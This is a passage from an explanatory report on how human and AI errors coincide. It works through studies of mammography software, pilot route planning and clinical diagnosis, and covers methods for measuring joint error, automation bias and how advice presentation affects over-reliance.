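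### A worked example from mammography

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms for a human reader. It considers only women who have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer. The figures are illustrative, but the paper describes their orders of magnitude as realistic.

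| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in real screening | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it although the software marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the software has missed it | 18% | 90% |
| Both miss it | 1.3% | 36.9% |

The last row is the product of the second and fourth. Weighting it by each group's share of cancers gives 0.9 × 1.26% + 0.1 × 36.9%, so the software and the reader both miss about 4.8% of all cancers. The software misses 10.4% overall and the reader 18.9%, so multiplying these overall rates would give only 2.0%. The difficult tenth of the cancers accounts for 76% of the joint failures.

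Splitting the cases into classes and multiplying the two error rates within each class gives a better estimate, 3.4%, but it is still too low. Littlewood and colleagues show that the covariance has two parts, one from differences between classes and one from links between the errors within a class. Here each part adds about 1.4 percentage points. The within-class part could mean that some "difficult" cancers are much harder than others for both the readers and the AI, or that readers relax when they see no mark. Strigini and colleagues warn that figures like these cannot separate the two explanations.

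Suppose the developers can cut the software's miss rate by a factor of ten, but only for one class. The easy cancers look like the obvious choice because there are nine times as many of them. For each class, the reader's miss rate is

reader's misses when the software is right + software's miss rate × *t*,

where *t* is how much more often the reader misses a cancer when the software has missed it. It is 4 percentage points for easy cancers and 50 for difficult ones.

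| | Reader misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Present software | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Ten times fewer misses on easy cancers | 18.7% | 3.8% |
| Ten times fewer misses on difficult cancers | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The improvement on easy cancers barely helps, because readers find most of those cancers whether or not the software marks them. The same effort on difficult cancers prevents about eight times as many misses. Even with flawless software, readers would still miss 16.6% of cancers, because they sometimes dismiss correct marks. The calculation assumes that readers keep behaving as before. Strigini and colleagues note that readers might become less attentive as the software improves, or might not notice the improvement, since cancers that the software misses are rare in daily work.

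### Error correlation and its pitfalls

Researchers often report an error correlation instead of a covariance. This is the covariance rescaled so that 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that both parties always fail on the same cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the formula for converting it back:

Pr(both wrong) = *HA* + correlation × √(*H*(1 − *H*) × *A*(1 − *A*)),

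where *H* and *A* are the error rates of the person and the AI. For the cancers at Johns Hopkins, the correlation between the radiologists' misses and the software's is about 0.60.

A low correlation between human and AI errors can hide a serious problem when errors are rare. Suppose the operators and the AI are each wrong on 1% of incidents and the correlation is only 0.1. Both are then wrong on about 0.11% of incidents, about 11 times the 0.01% expected if their errors were independent. Anyone judging the safety of an arrangement should ask for the joint error rate and treat the correlation as a supplement.

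Guo and colleagues also derive a threshold for the correlation. Above it, no rule that chooses between two answers by confidence can beat the better party. In their simplest formula, the threshold roughly equals the two parties' accuracy. But that formula is reliable only when both do little better than guessing, so it can't be used to set a pass mark for radiologists or plant operators.

### A measurement on nearly 4,000 items

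Shi and colleagues had people and AI models judge the same 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, and which statements about a culture were true. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the human answer. Without assistance, people were right on 62.5% of items and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 65.3%.

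| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

If the errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13.0% of items (37.5% × 34.7%), but the observed rate was nine percentage points higher. Part of that gap comes from mixing easy and hard datasets. On the held-out test items, people and Sonnet were each right about 80% of the time on factual questions but only about 47% on deceptive messages.

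The researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, because studying how errors overlap requires enough errors. The 22.0% is therefore not an estimate of joint error in ordinary work.

People and AI can have opposite weaknesses within the same dataset. On robot tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. On safe tasks, Sonnet correctly accepted 15 that people refused, and people correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused. Sonnet's approvals therefore need a human check more than its refusals do, which an average over all the robot tasks would not show.

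People also complemented an AI better than another AI did. The correlation between people's errors and a model's errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On seven of the eight datasets, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, even though people were less accurate overall. An organisation that chooses a second opinion by accuracy alone may therefore choose the less useful one.

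Making use of these differences is harder. A perfect rule for choosing between the human and the AI answer would have gained 12.7 points over Sonnet alone. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal and other settings. Even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse on average than always using the answer of whichever party was better overall.

### How assistance changed the overlap

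Shi and colleagues also tested two ways for an AI to help people with the same items. With the Top-N method, Sonnet offered up to three answers, each with a short reason. The answers were in random order and didn't show Sonnet's confidence, so that people would not just take the first or most confident one. With the other method, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

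| | People right, all items | People right where the AI was wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 22.0% |
| Top-N help from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 27.6% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 23.4% |
| Subtask help from Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 28.6% |

The last column follows from the others. For example, Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and people with Top-N help were wrong on 79.4% of those. With Gemini's help, people became more accurate overall, but joint errors rose by about five percentage points. People were more accurate on items Gemini got right and less accurate on items it got wrong, presumably because they adopted some of its mistakes. Tracking only the accuracy of final decisions would have shown an improvement and missed the rise in joint errors.

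These comparisons are observational, because the researchers collected the conditions as separate studies and their records don't establish random assignment. They also scored people against the answers each model gave on its own, which could differ from the advice people saw on the screen. On two datasets, the models answering on their own could search the web, but the assistants could not. Still, the assisted groups did better where the AI was right, whereas a group of less able people would have done worse on every kind of item. This suggests that the results reflect the assistance rather than differences in ability.

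### An AI of uncertain quality

All these calculations require the true answers, which an organisation doesn't yet have when it uses a new model or faces a new kind of incident. Byun and Wilder asked when a person can safely use an AI whose accuracy is uncertain, meaning that using its estimates never makes the person's decisions worse on average, at any level of accuracy the person considers possible.

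In their model, the person and the AI each make a noisy estimate of some quantity, such as how fast a reservoir will empty. The person can compare the two sets of estimates cheaply, but seldom learns the truth. To gain safely, the person must be willing to assume two things. One is a minimum for how closely the AI's estimates follow the truth, the covariance δ. The other is a maximum for how strongly the AI's errors go along with the person's own, the covariance γ. For predictions scored by squared error, a safe gain is possible exactly when

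γ < δ × (share of the variation in the person's estimates that is noise).

If the person's and the AI's errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, γ is zero or less, and any useful AI meets the requirement. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, whether the AI meets it depends on the person. When δ is at least 0.5, γ must stay below 0.1 for an expert whose estimates are one-fifth noise, and below 0.3 for a novice whose estimates are three-fifths noise. So an AI of uncertain quality can be safe for the novice to use but unsafe for the expert. The requirement exists because the person is unsure how the AI's estimates relate to the truth. If they knew exactly, any information in those estimates that they lacked would help.

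To see whether real models meet the condition, Byun and Wilder compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, released in 2025. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, human and model errors had a correlation of 0.963, and safely combining the forecasts gave no visible improvement. On 43 social science survey experiments, where the task was to predict effect sizes, the correlation was 0.216, and the safe combination reduced squared error by about 3%.

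The correlation of 0.963 probably overstates how far people and models share blind spots, because some of it comes from outcomes that neither could have predicted. For example, two forecasters who give every event a 50% chance make identical errors each time, since only the outcome varies. Similarly, a person and a model will both miss a cancer that is not visible on the image.

The researchers also tried to make the models' errors more different through instructions, such as asking for contrarian reasoning. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task, contrarian reasoning on the survey experiments, changed the correlation from positive to negative (−0.338). The model's own predictions became less accurate, but the combination with human forecasts improved, and its squared error was about 6% below that of the human forecasts alone. A developer who tunes a model only for its own accuracy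 could lose this benefit.

### Evidence that people and language models err differently

Results are more encouraging in medical diagnosis than in forecasting. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups combining people and AI were the most accurate at diagnosing patients from short written descriptions. Mixed groups would be unlikely to be more accurate if their human and AI members made the same errors on the same patients. Diagnosis also suits mixed groups because there are many possible answers. A person and an AI that are wrong for different reasons will usually name different diseases, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

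*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) offers a more direct measure. After seeing the AI's advice, doctors corrected 35.4–47.2% of their wrong first diagnoses, depending on the doctor, so the AI cannot have shared all of their errors. They also sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong suggestion. The study broke its results down by how common the disease was, and found collaboration especially helpful for rare diseases, where doctors working alone did worst.

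These findings are compatible with the others, because a language model may have read hundreds of accounts of a rare disease but can't learn from reading how an undecided event will turn out. In the studies by Shi and colleagues and Byun and Wilder, the error correlations between people and AI ranged from 0.22 to 0.96 when the models had no special instructions to make their errors more different. An organisation therefore has to measure its own error correlation rather than use a figure from another field.

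### How to run the measurement

To measure joint error, the person and the AI must work on the same cases. Error rates from two different sets of cases, however large, cannot show how often both get the same case wrong. For each case, the organisation needs the AI's answer, the person's answer before seeing it, and the person's final decision after seeing it. It also needs the correct answer from an independent source, such as a biopsy.

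*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) lists the eight possible patterns of right and wrong across the three answers. The four in which the AI is wrong matter most for joint error.

| Person alone | AI | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Joint error that was there before the advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Joint error that appeared after the advice |
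| Right | Wrong | Right | The person kept to a correct answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person found an answer that neither had given |

Recording the person's unaided answer also helps with the ambiguity in the mammography example, because if an excess of joint errors appears only after the advice, the advice is probably the cause. People who judge the same case twice may improve through practice, so it is better to choose at random which cases each person sees with advice and which without.

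The people in the test should make decisions the way they do at work. On the cultural questions that Shi and colleagues used, groups of three were right on 71.0% of items and individuals on 60.2%. If one operator decides alone at night, a test with panels of three will make joint errors look rarer than they are.

The same researchers describe two mistakes that nearly reversed their results. On one dataset, leftover data from an earlier stage gave unassisted items more than seven answers each, while assisted items had about three. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the difference in group size alone made assistance look harmful. On another dataset, their software silently discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because people had typed them in an unexpected format, but only 0.08% of answers from people who worked through Gemini's subtasks. This difference accounted for most of the method's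 apparent benefit. Before comparing conditions, the analyst should check that they have the same number of answers per case and lost about the same share of answers.

The next step is to divide the cases into classes. Nobody knows beforehand how difficult each case will be, so the classes must be based on things staff can see at the time, such as the type of scanner, the number of active alarms or a patient's earlier surgery. The analyst should define the classes before looking at the results. Otherwise it is easy to choose a class that fits a handful of errors, and its error rate will be high because of that choice.

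The final step is to re-weight the results to the real case mix:

joint error rate = sum over classes of (share of the class in real work × joint error rate in the class).

Tests usually contain more hard cases than daily work, since a test with very few of them would take years. In the trial that Strigini and colleagues imagined, 20% of the cancers were difficult. Both the reader and the software missed 8.4% of the cancers in that trial, but re-weighting to 10% difficult cancers lowers the figure to 4.8%. If difficult cancers rose to 30%, the figure would be 12.0%, even with the same reader and software. It makes sense to repeat the calculation for the worst mix the organisation expects, such as that of a stormy night.

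Re-weighting assumes that the error rates within each class stay the same outside the test, which is doubtful for people when targets are rare. In a study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, and better weights can't correct for that difference. The organisation can mix test cases into ordinary work, as those researchers did, or treat the laboratory error rate as a lower limit.

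### How many cases are enough

Suppose the person and the AI have handled 300 cases of some class without a joint error. If the true joint error rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no joint errors would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The organisation can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%, but the record doesn't support a stronger claim. As a rule of thumb, when there have been no joint errors, the 95% limit is three divided by the number of cases.

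Stronger claims require far more evidence. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000, and 46,000 to show the same for one in 10,000. They also advise treating a program as new after every fix and counting only the demands since then. The same caution applies to a model that its developer updates several times a year, because most of a long failure-free record may come from versions no longer in use.

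Rare incidents happen too seldom for one organisation to collect the number of cases needed. If a class makes up one case in 10,000, an organisation has to handle about three million cases to collect 300 of that class. The 24,427 examinations at Johns Hopkins would have contained two or three such cases. Pooling data from many hospitals or plants helps if their staff, equipment and models are similar enough for the results to apply to each site.

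Joint errors in a very rare class of incident barely change the overall figures. If a class makes up one in 10,000 cases, and the person and the AI are both wrong on half of that class, it adds only 0.005 percentage points to the overall joint error rate. Reports should therefore give results for small classes separately and as counts. From "six joint errors in 40 cases", a reader can work out that the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%, which isn't possible from "15%" alone.

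Finding a serious weakness takes far fewer cases than ruling one out. If the human and the AI are both wrong on the same half of the cases in a class, ten cases have a 99.9% chance of including at least one joint error. Most organisations can obtain ten cases of a rare incident, even if they have to build some.

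## How AI advice adds to joint error and how its presentation changes that

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting AI advice when it is wrong. It turns the AI's error into a joint error when the person would have been right alone. How often it happens depends partly on what the screen shows and when, which an organisation can usually change more easily than its model or staff.

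### How wrong advice takes hold

Suppose the fire retardant from the earlier example has reached the waterworks. The meters show clearer water, and the AI system recommends a smaller dose of treatment chemicals. An operator without that recommendation would have to ask why the water had cleared in the middle of a wet week, and might telephone someone upstream. An operator who has it asks only whether a smaller dose would do any harm. The recommendation also implies an explanation, that the river has settled. Checking that explanation against the meters will always confirm it, because the AI system derived it from the meter readings.

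An operator needs to know something about an incident to have a reason to overrule the advice. The operator has plenty of reasons to draw on with a familiar fault, but only a vague unease about the retardant. People are therefore worst at resisting wrong advice on the incidents where the AI is most likely to give it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites research in which users deferred to an algorithm more as its output became harder to check.

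*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures over-reliance by how often people give up a correct first answer for wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model, and their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician resisted the model's advice only 64.6% of the time, so about a third of the model errors that physicians could have caught became joint errors.

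This measure can miss reliance on the AI when the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer. The person doesn't switch answers, so the study records no reliance, even though the AI's agreement may have stopped them from looking further.

### The flight-planning experiment

Airline pilots often have to reroute mid-flight because of the weather. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues tested three designs of a planning program on 30 pilots, ten per design. All the designs showed the same maps of weather and wind and calculated the fuel and arrival time for any route, but they differed in who proposed the route. In the sketching design, the pilot drew it waypoint by waypoint. In the on-request design, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. In the automatic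 design, the program proposed a route as soon as the case opened, and the pilot could accept it, request another or draw one.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases. The program could handle three of them, but the researchers had chosen the remaining one because they knew the program would make a poor suggestion. In that case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio faced thunderstorms scattered over a large area. The program treated the forecast as certain, and when told to avoid all turbulence and rain, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. A western route was better because summer storms in Texas are volatile and these two could easily have grown together.

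| Design | Chose the poor eastern route | Explored more than one kind of route |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| On request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Four times as many pilots accepted the poor plan with the automatic design as with sketching. Yet the pilots with the automatic design had also explored the most. Several of them worked out a western route, saw that the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end of it, and rejected it. They then went back to the eastern route without asking what would happen there if the forecast was wrong. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route. The program's suggestion had become the default, and the pilots judged the alternatives more harshly. Smith and colleagues consider "overreliance" a shallow label because it doesn't explain how the pilots went wrong.

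An easier case shows how a suggestion can narrow the search for routes. Pilots who sketched a route north of a storm had to zoom in to pick the next waypoint, and saw how close one option came to the storm. That led them to wonder whether the storm might drift, and six of the ten routed farther from it. Pilots given a computed route tended to look at it on the national map and decide it was fine. Six of the sketching pilots examined several routes in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups.

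Sketching also had drawbacks. In another case, four of the ten sketching pilots flew south of a storm into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Only one of the 20 other pilots did. In the Texas case, one sketching pilot drew a detour around the entire storm that burned 24% more fuel than the western route. Another drew the poor eastern route unaided, choosing each waypoint without considering the whole route.

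The groups were so small that a gap of at least four to one in this direction would occur about 15% of the time even if the designs made no difference. The pilots' accounts of their reasoning are more convincing evidence for the result than the count. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, but experience did not seem to help.

### When the computer marks nothing

A system that only raises warnings also gives advice when it raises none. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied this in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, using software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Of the 60 cases they chose, 30 had cancer, and they picked 20 of those because the software had failed to mark the cancer. Twenty film readers saw the cases with the software's marks, and another 19 saw them without.

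| What the software had done | Cancers found by readers with the marks | Cancers found by readers without them |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other areas | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it.

Alberdi and colleagues think that some readers stopped searching early because the software had marked nothing. Others may have noticed something suspicious and then talked themselves out of it. These readers would have been using the software to judge spots, although it was designed only to help find them. This can be reasonable, because the software put so many marks on healthy breasts that a film with none was informative. Readers with the software were right about 94% of the healthy women whose films had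 no marks, compared with 88% for readers without it. The lack of marks spared some healthy women further tests, but it also led readers to miss cancers.

The readers were not randomly assigned, and those with the software also did somewhat worse on cancers it had marked correctly, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the groups. The software missed two thirds of the cancers here, compared with about 30% in an earlier trial in which the same readers had used it. The readers were slow to notice this change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the software had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful. Operators may be just as slow to notice when an unfamiliar kind of incident makes their AI system less reliable.

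A later experiment supports the main finding with a fairer comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how ten British screening readers each read 60 examinations with and without AI. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI missed was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Again, the test was small and included an artificially large number of AI errors.

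An average can hide effects like these. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, re-analysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers had seen 180 cases both with and without the software. The trial had found no significant effect on accuracy, but the re-analysis found that the software raised the 44 weaker readers' detection rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points and lowered the six best readers' rate on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points. The evidence is weak, because the re-analysis was exploratory, defined the groups after looking at the data, and had only six readers in the stronger group. Still, it suggests that advice may do the most harm to the performance of the people an organisation relies on for its hardest cases.

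### Does experience protect people?

Sánchez describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested what happens when the AI suggests a wrong answer. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

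| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The fall in accuracy partly reflects the loss of a correct hint, because it is measured against accuracy with correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a different experiment, in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their own unaided baseline.

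Experts can be harder to mislead on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI system wrongly marked harmless features of blood vessels in the brain as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. This is probably because an expert can recognise a harmless variant in the marked vessel, whereas a rating of suspicion is a judgement that cannot be checked against anything. If so, experts are protected by their knowledge of that particular kind of case, and they have little more of that knowledge than a novice when an incident is unusual.

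General training on AI and explanations of its output do not reliably fill this gap. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another experiment in Sánchez's review, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

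These experiments probably exaggerate the harm in some workplaces. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that most of them force the clinician to accept or reject a diagnosis, whereas wrong advice might still prompt a doctor to order a test that reveals the correct one. This is a good argument where tests are available and there is time to run them. The waterworks operators have twenty minutes of water left, so their situation is closer to that in the experiments.

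### Correlation neglect

Correlation neglect means treating agreement between a person and an AI as independent confirmation when they share evidence. Agreement between two colleagues is good evidence that they are right if they reached the conclusion independently, but much weaker evidence if both read the same faulty meter.

Correlation between human and AI errors matters most for rare incidents, because detecting them depends heavily on combining weak evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. But if half of the doctor's false alarms also set off the AI,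 because both react to the same harmless shadow, the chance when both flag a patient is only about 9%. A doctor who overlooks this correlation would still estimate 83.1%, although most patients flagged by both would be healthy.

Amin and colleagues also derive a formula for estimates, such as how many hours a reservoir will last. In their model, the person correctly knows how reliable both sources are, but combines them as if they were independent. The person's average squared error is then

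loss = 1/*T* + 2λτₐ/*T*², where *T* = τ₀ + τₕ + τₐ.

Each τ is a precision, which is one divided by the variance, so a higher value means less uncertainty. τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τₕ is the precision of the person's own information, and τₐ is the precision of the AI's information. λ is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The first term is the loss the person would have if the two sources were independent, and the second is the penalty for their overlap.

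Suppose each reading at the waterworks has a precision of 1. Prior knowledge is worth one reading, the operator has nine, and the AI uses five, four of which the operator has already seen. Then τ₀ = 1, τₕ = 9, τₐ = 5, λ = 0.8 and *T* = 15, so

loss = 1/15 + (2 × 0.8 × 5)/15² = 0.067 + 0.036 = 0.102.

Without the AI's advice, the operator's loss would have been 1/(1 + 9) = 0.100. The advice included one new reading, but it still made the estimate slightly worse because the operator counted the other four readings twice. Correctly allowing for the overlap would have reduced the loss to 0.097.

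In this model, the increase in error is always small. Even with complete overlap, the loss is at most one eighth higher than when the person works alone. The effect on confidence is larger. The operator believes the loss has fallen by a third, to 0.067, when it has risen. People who feel that sure of an estimate are unlikely to call for help or choose a cautious action. On an unfamiliar incident, the increase in loss could also exceed one eighth, because people may assume the AI is as reliable as usual when it is not.

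According to the formula, the AI's advice improves the estimate if the person already has less than half of the AI's information, even when they neglect the overlap. If they have more than half, the advice helps only if τₐ exceeds (τ₀ + τₕ)(2λ − 1), which is 6 in the example. Amin and colleagues recommend training AI systems to predict what people miss and designing screens that separate new information from what the user already has. The waterworks could start by listing the meters behind each recommendation, so that an operator can see that the AI has no evidence of its own.

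*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extended the model to yes-or-no decisions and to people who trust the AI too little. It found that a more capable AI can reduce the accuracy of people who neglect the overlap, and that too little trust can partly cancel out the double-counting. An organisation that corrects its staff's distrust without addressing the overlap may therefore make their decisions less accurate.

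### Advice before or after the person's own judgement

One way to reduce over-reliance is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports that this worked in earlier experiments, but that users disliked it and had no support while making their first decision. Deciding first also takes time in an emergency.

Telling people to look at the case before the advice does not seem to be enough. The readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues had instructions to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the software's marks, but they didn't have to record a decision first. The 46 physicians had to commit to an answer first, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

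The order in which doctors receive the AI's opinion may matter less for average accuracy. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors received the AI's opinion first and others received it second. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources alone, but this average result is weak evidence about cases where the AI is wrong.

Deciding first creates a new risk if the person tells the AI what they decided. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that this can make the AI's advice better or worse. An AI that has read a doctor's mistaken diagnosis may repeat it, and the doctor may then mistake the repetition for a second opinion. It is safer to record the person's judgement but withhold it from the AI until the AI has answered.

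Evidence on rare cases is limited. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* had 42 physicians diagnose 40 cases alone and then again with a language model on the same day. Because everyone saw the same cases twice in the same order, the study can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of a second look. It also had no group that saw the advice first, so it doesn't show whether the order matters for rare diseases.

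### One recommendation or several

A list of options is more likely than a single recommendation to include a good answer, and it leaves the person something to decide. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested this idea with physicians treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers used only complex cases because their model gave good advice overall but did worse on these. They randomly assigned each physician to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Every physician also handled one case without advice, and these decisions were often poor, so switching the AI off for difficult cases may not prevent errors.

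A list can still limit the search to what is on it. In the study by Shi and colleagues, joint errors were more common when people saw up to three suggested answers than when they had no help. Smith and colleagues propose a more varied list, with the best route of each kind, such as one north of a storm and one south. Pilots would then have to compare the routes, and might ask which would be safer if the forecast was wrong. The researchers have not tested this, and they warn that pilots could fixate on the listed routes and overlook a better one. A list of options to avoid leaves the most room for the person's own ideas, but if the AI has misunderstood the incident, the list may rule out the right action.

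### Criticism of the person's plan

An AI system can also point out problems with a plan after the person has made it. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a tool called AI Consult checked clinicians' work during real visits and showed a red warning when it found a serious problem. Over time, the clinicians who saw these warnings made fewer of the mistakes that trigger them. This is encouraging because people who work with an AI might be expected to lose skill.

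However, these mistakes were common ones, and an AI critic can only flag errors it can detect. If it has no information about the retardant, it will not flag a plan that ignores it, and the operator may take the lack of an objection as approval, as the film readers seem to have done with unmarked mammograms. A partial remedy, which none of these trials tested, is for the critic to report what it could check, so that operators can tell whether it found no problem or lacked the information to judge.

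### Support for the whole process

Zhang and colleagues compared recommendations, which arrive at the end of a decision, with support that begins earlier. They gave 32 professional pilots a tablet with a table of nearby airports, in one of four versions. One version had no AI. Another recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. A third, continuous version made no recommendations but highlighted possible problems at the surrounding airports throughout the flight, so that pilots could prepare. The last version combined these highlights with emergency recommendations.

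Each pilot flew three simulated flights that had to divert. In one, an engine failed and the system recommended a good airport. In another, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Many other flights would also be diverting to Hanover, but the system did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in the table.

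| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Time saved after the engine failure, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the increase with recommendations alone was statistically clear, and the 85-second saving is less certain than the other two. Two pilots in the recommendations group did think of the traffic, and both had ignored the recommendations and worked out their own options. Continuous support also had a bias, because it highlighted slightly wet runways in red at some airports, including Berlin, a good alternative. Several pilots said the runways were no problem but still found the red hard to disregard.

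The combined version looks like the best compromise. In a third scenario, where a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with the combined version decided about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this difference was also uncertain. Many had already chosen an airport for an urgent landing, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan. The advantage shrank when pilots had not prepared for the kind of emergency they faced. In the Hamburg case, they had mostly planned for an urgent landing near their current position but needed a suitable airport near their destination.

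Introducing AI earlier doesn't guarantee that people will avoid over-relying on it, especially if it offers conclusions instead of information. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient, and also found signs of over-reliance.

Across the two flight experiments, ten of the 18 pilots who automatically received a recommendation and nothing else from the AI took the poor option, compared with two of the 18 who had to find an option themselves. Pooling different experiments is crude, but a gap this wide would be very unlikely if recommendations had no effect. Doing without recommendations added about 3% to fuel use in one routine case and a minute and a half in another. If an organisation can tell which cases its AI handles badly, this is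 a strong argument for showing information without a recommendation in those cases.

In both experiments, though, the pilots already had the knowledge missing from the program. They knew that Texas storms can grow and that traffic from a closed airport goes elsewhere, and a better screen gave them a chance to think of this. Removing the recommendation at the waterworks would keep the operator wondering why the water had cleared, but would not give them the answer, because nobody there knows about the retardant.

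## How to find gaps in data and experience before use

Before an incident, a waterworks can find out where its operators and its AI both lack knowledge, which a better display can't supply. Someone has to list the conditions the works may face, count how often the AI and the staff have each met them, and test the ones with low counts.

### Listing the conditions

The list of conditions should be written before anyone looks at the training data, because a list drawn from the data can't include conditions missing from it. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), machine-learning developers mostly work with whatever data already exist, while safety engineers first specify the data they need, then revise that specification once a first batch shows how the environment varies.

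The search naturally starts with incident records, but they cover only what went wrong. Near misses add conditions that someone happened to handle well, and that person may soon retire. Design limits add conditions that have never occurred. If the supplier built the dosing model for river water between 2 and 22 °C, water at 24 °C is a gap. Interviews bring out what nobody wrote down, such as a valve that sticks in frost. Asking a fitter "What would you warn a new colleague about?" will probably reveal more than asking about risks.

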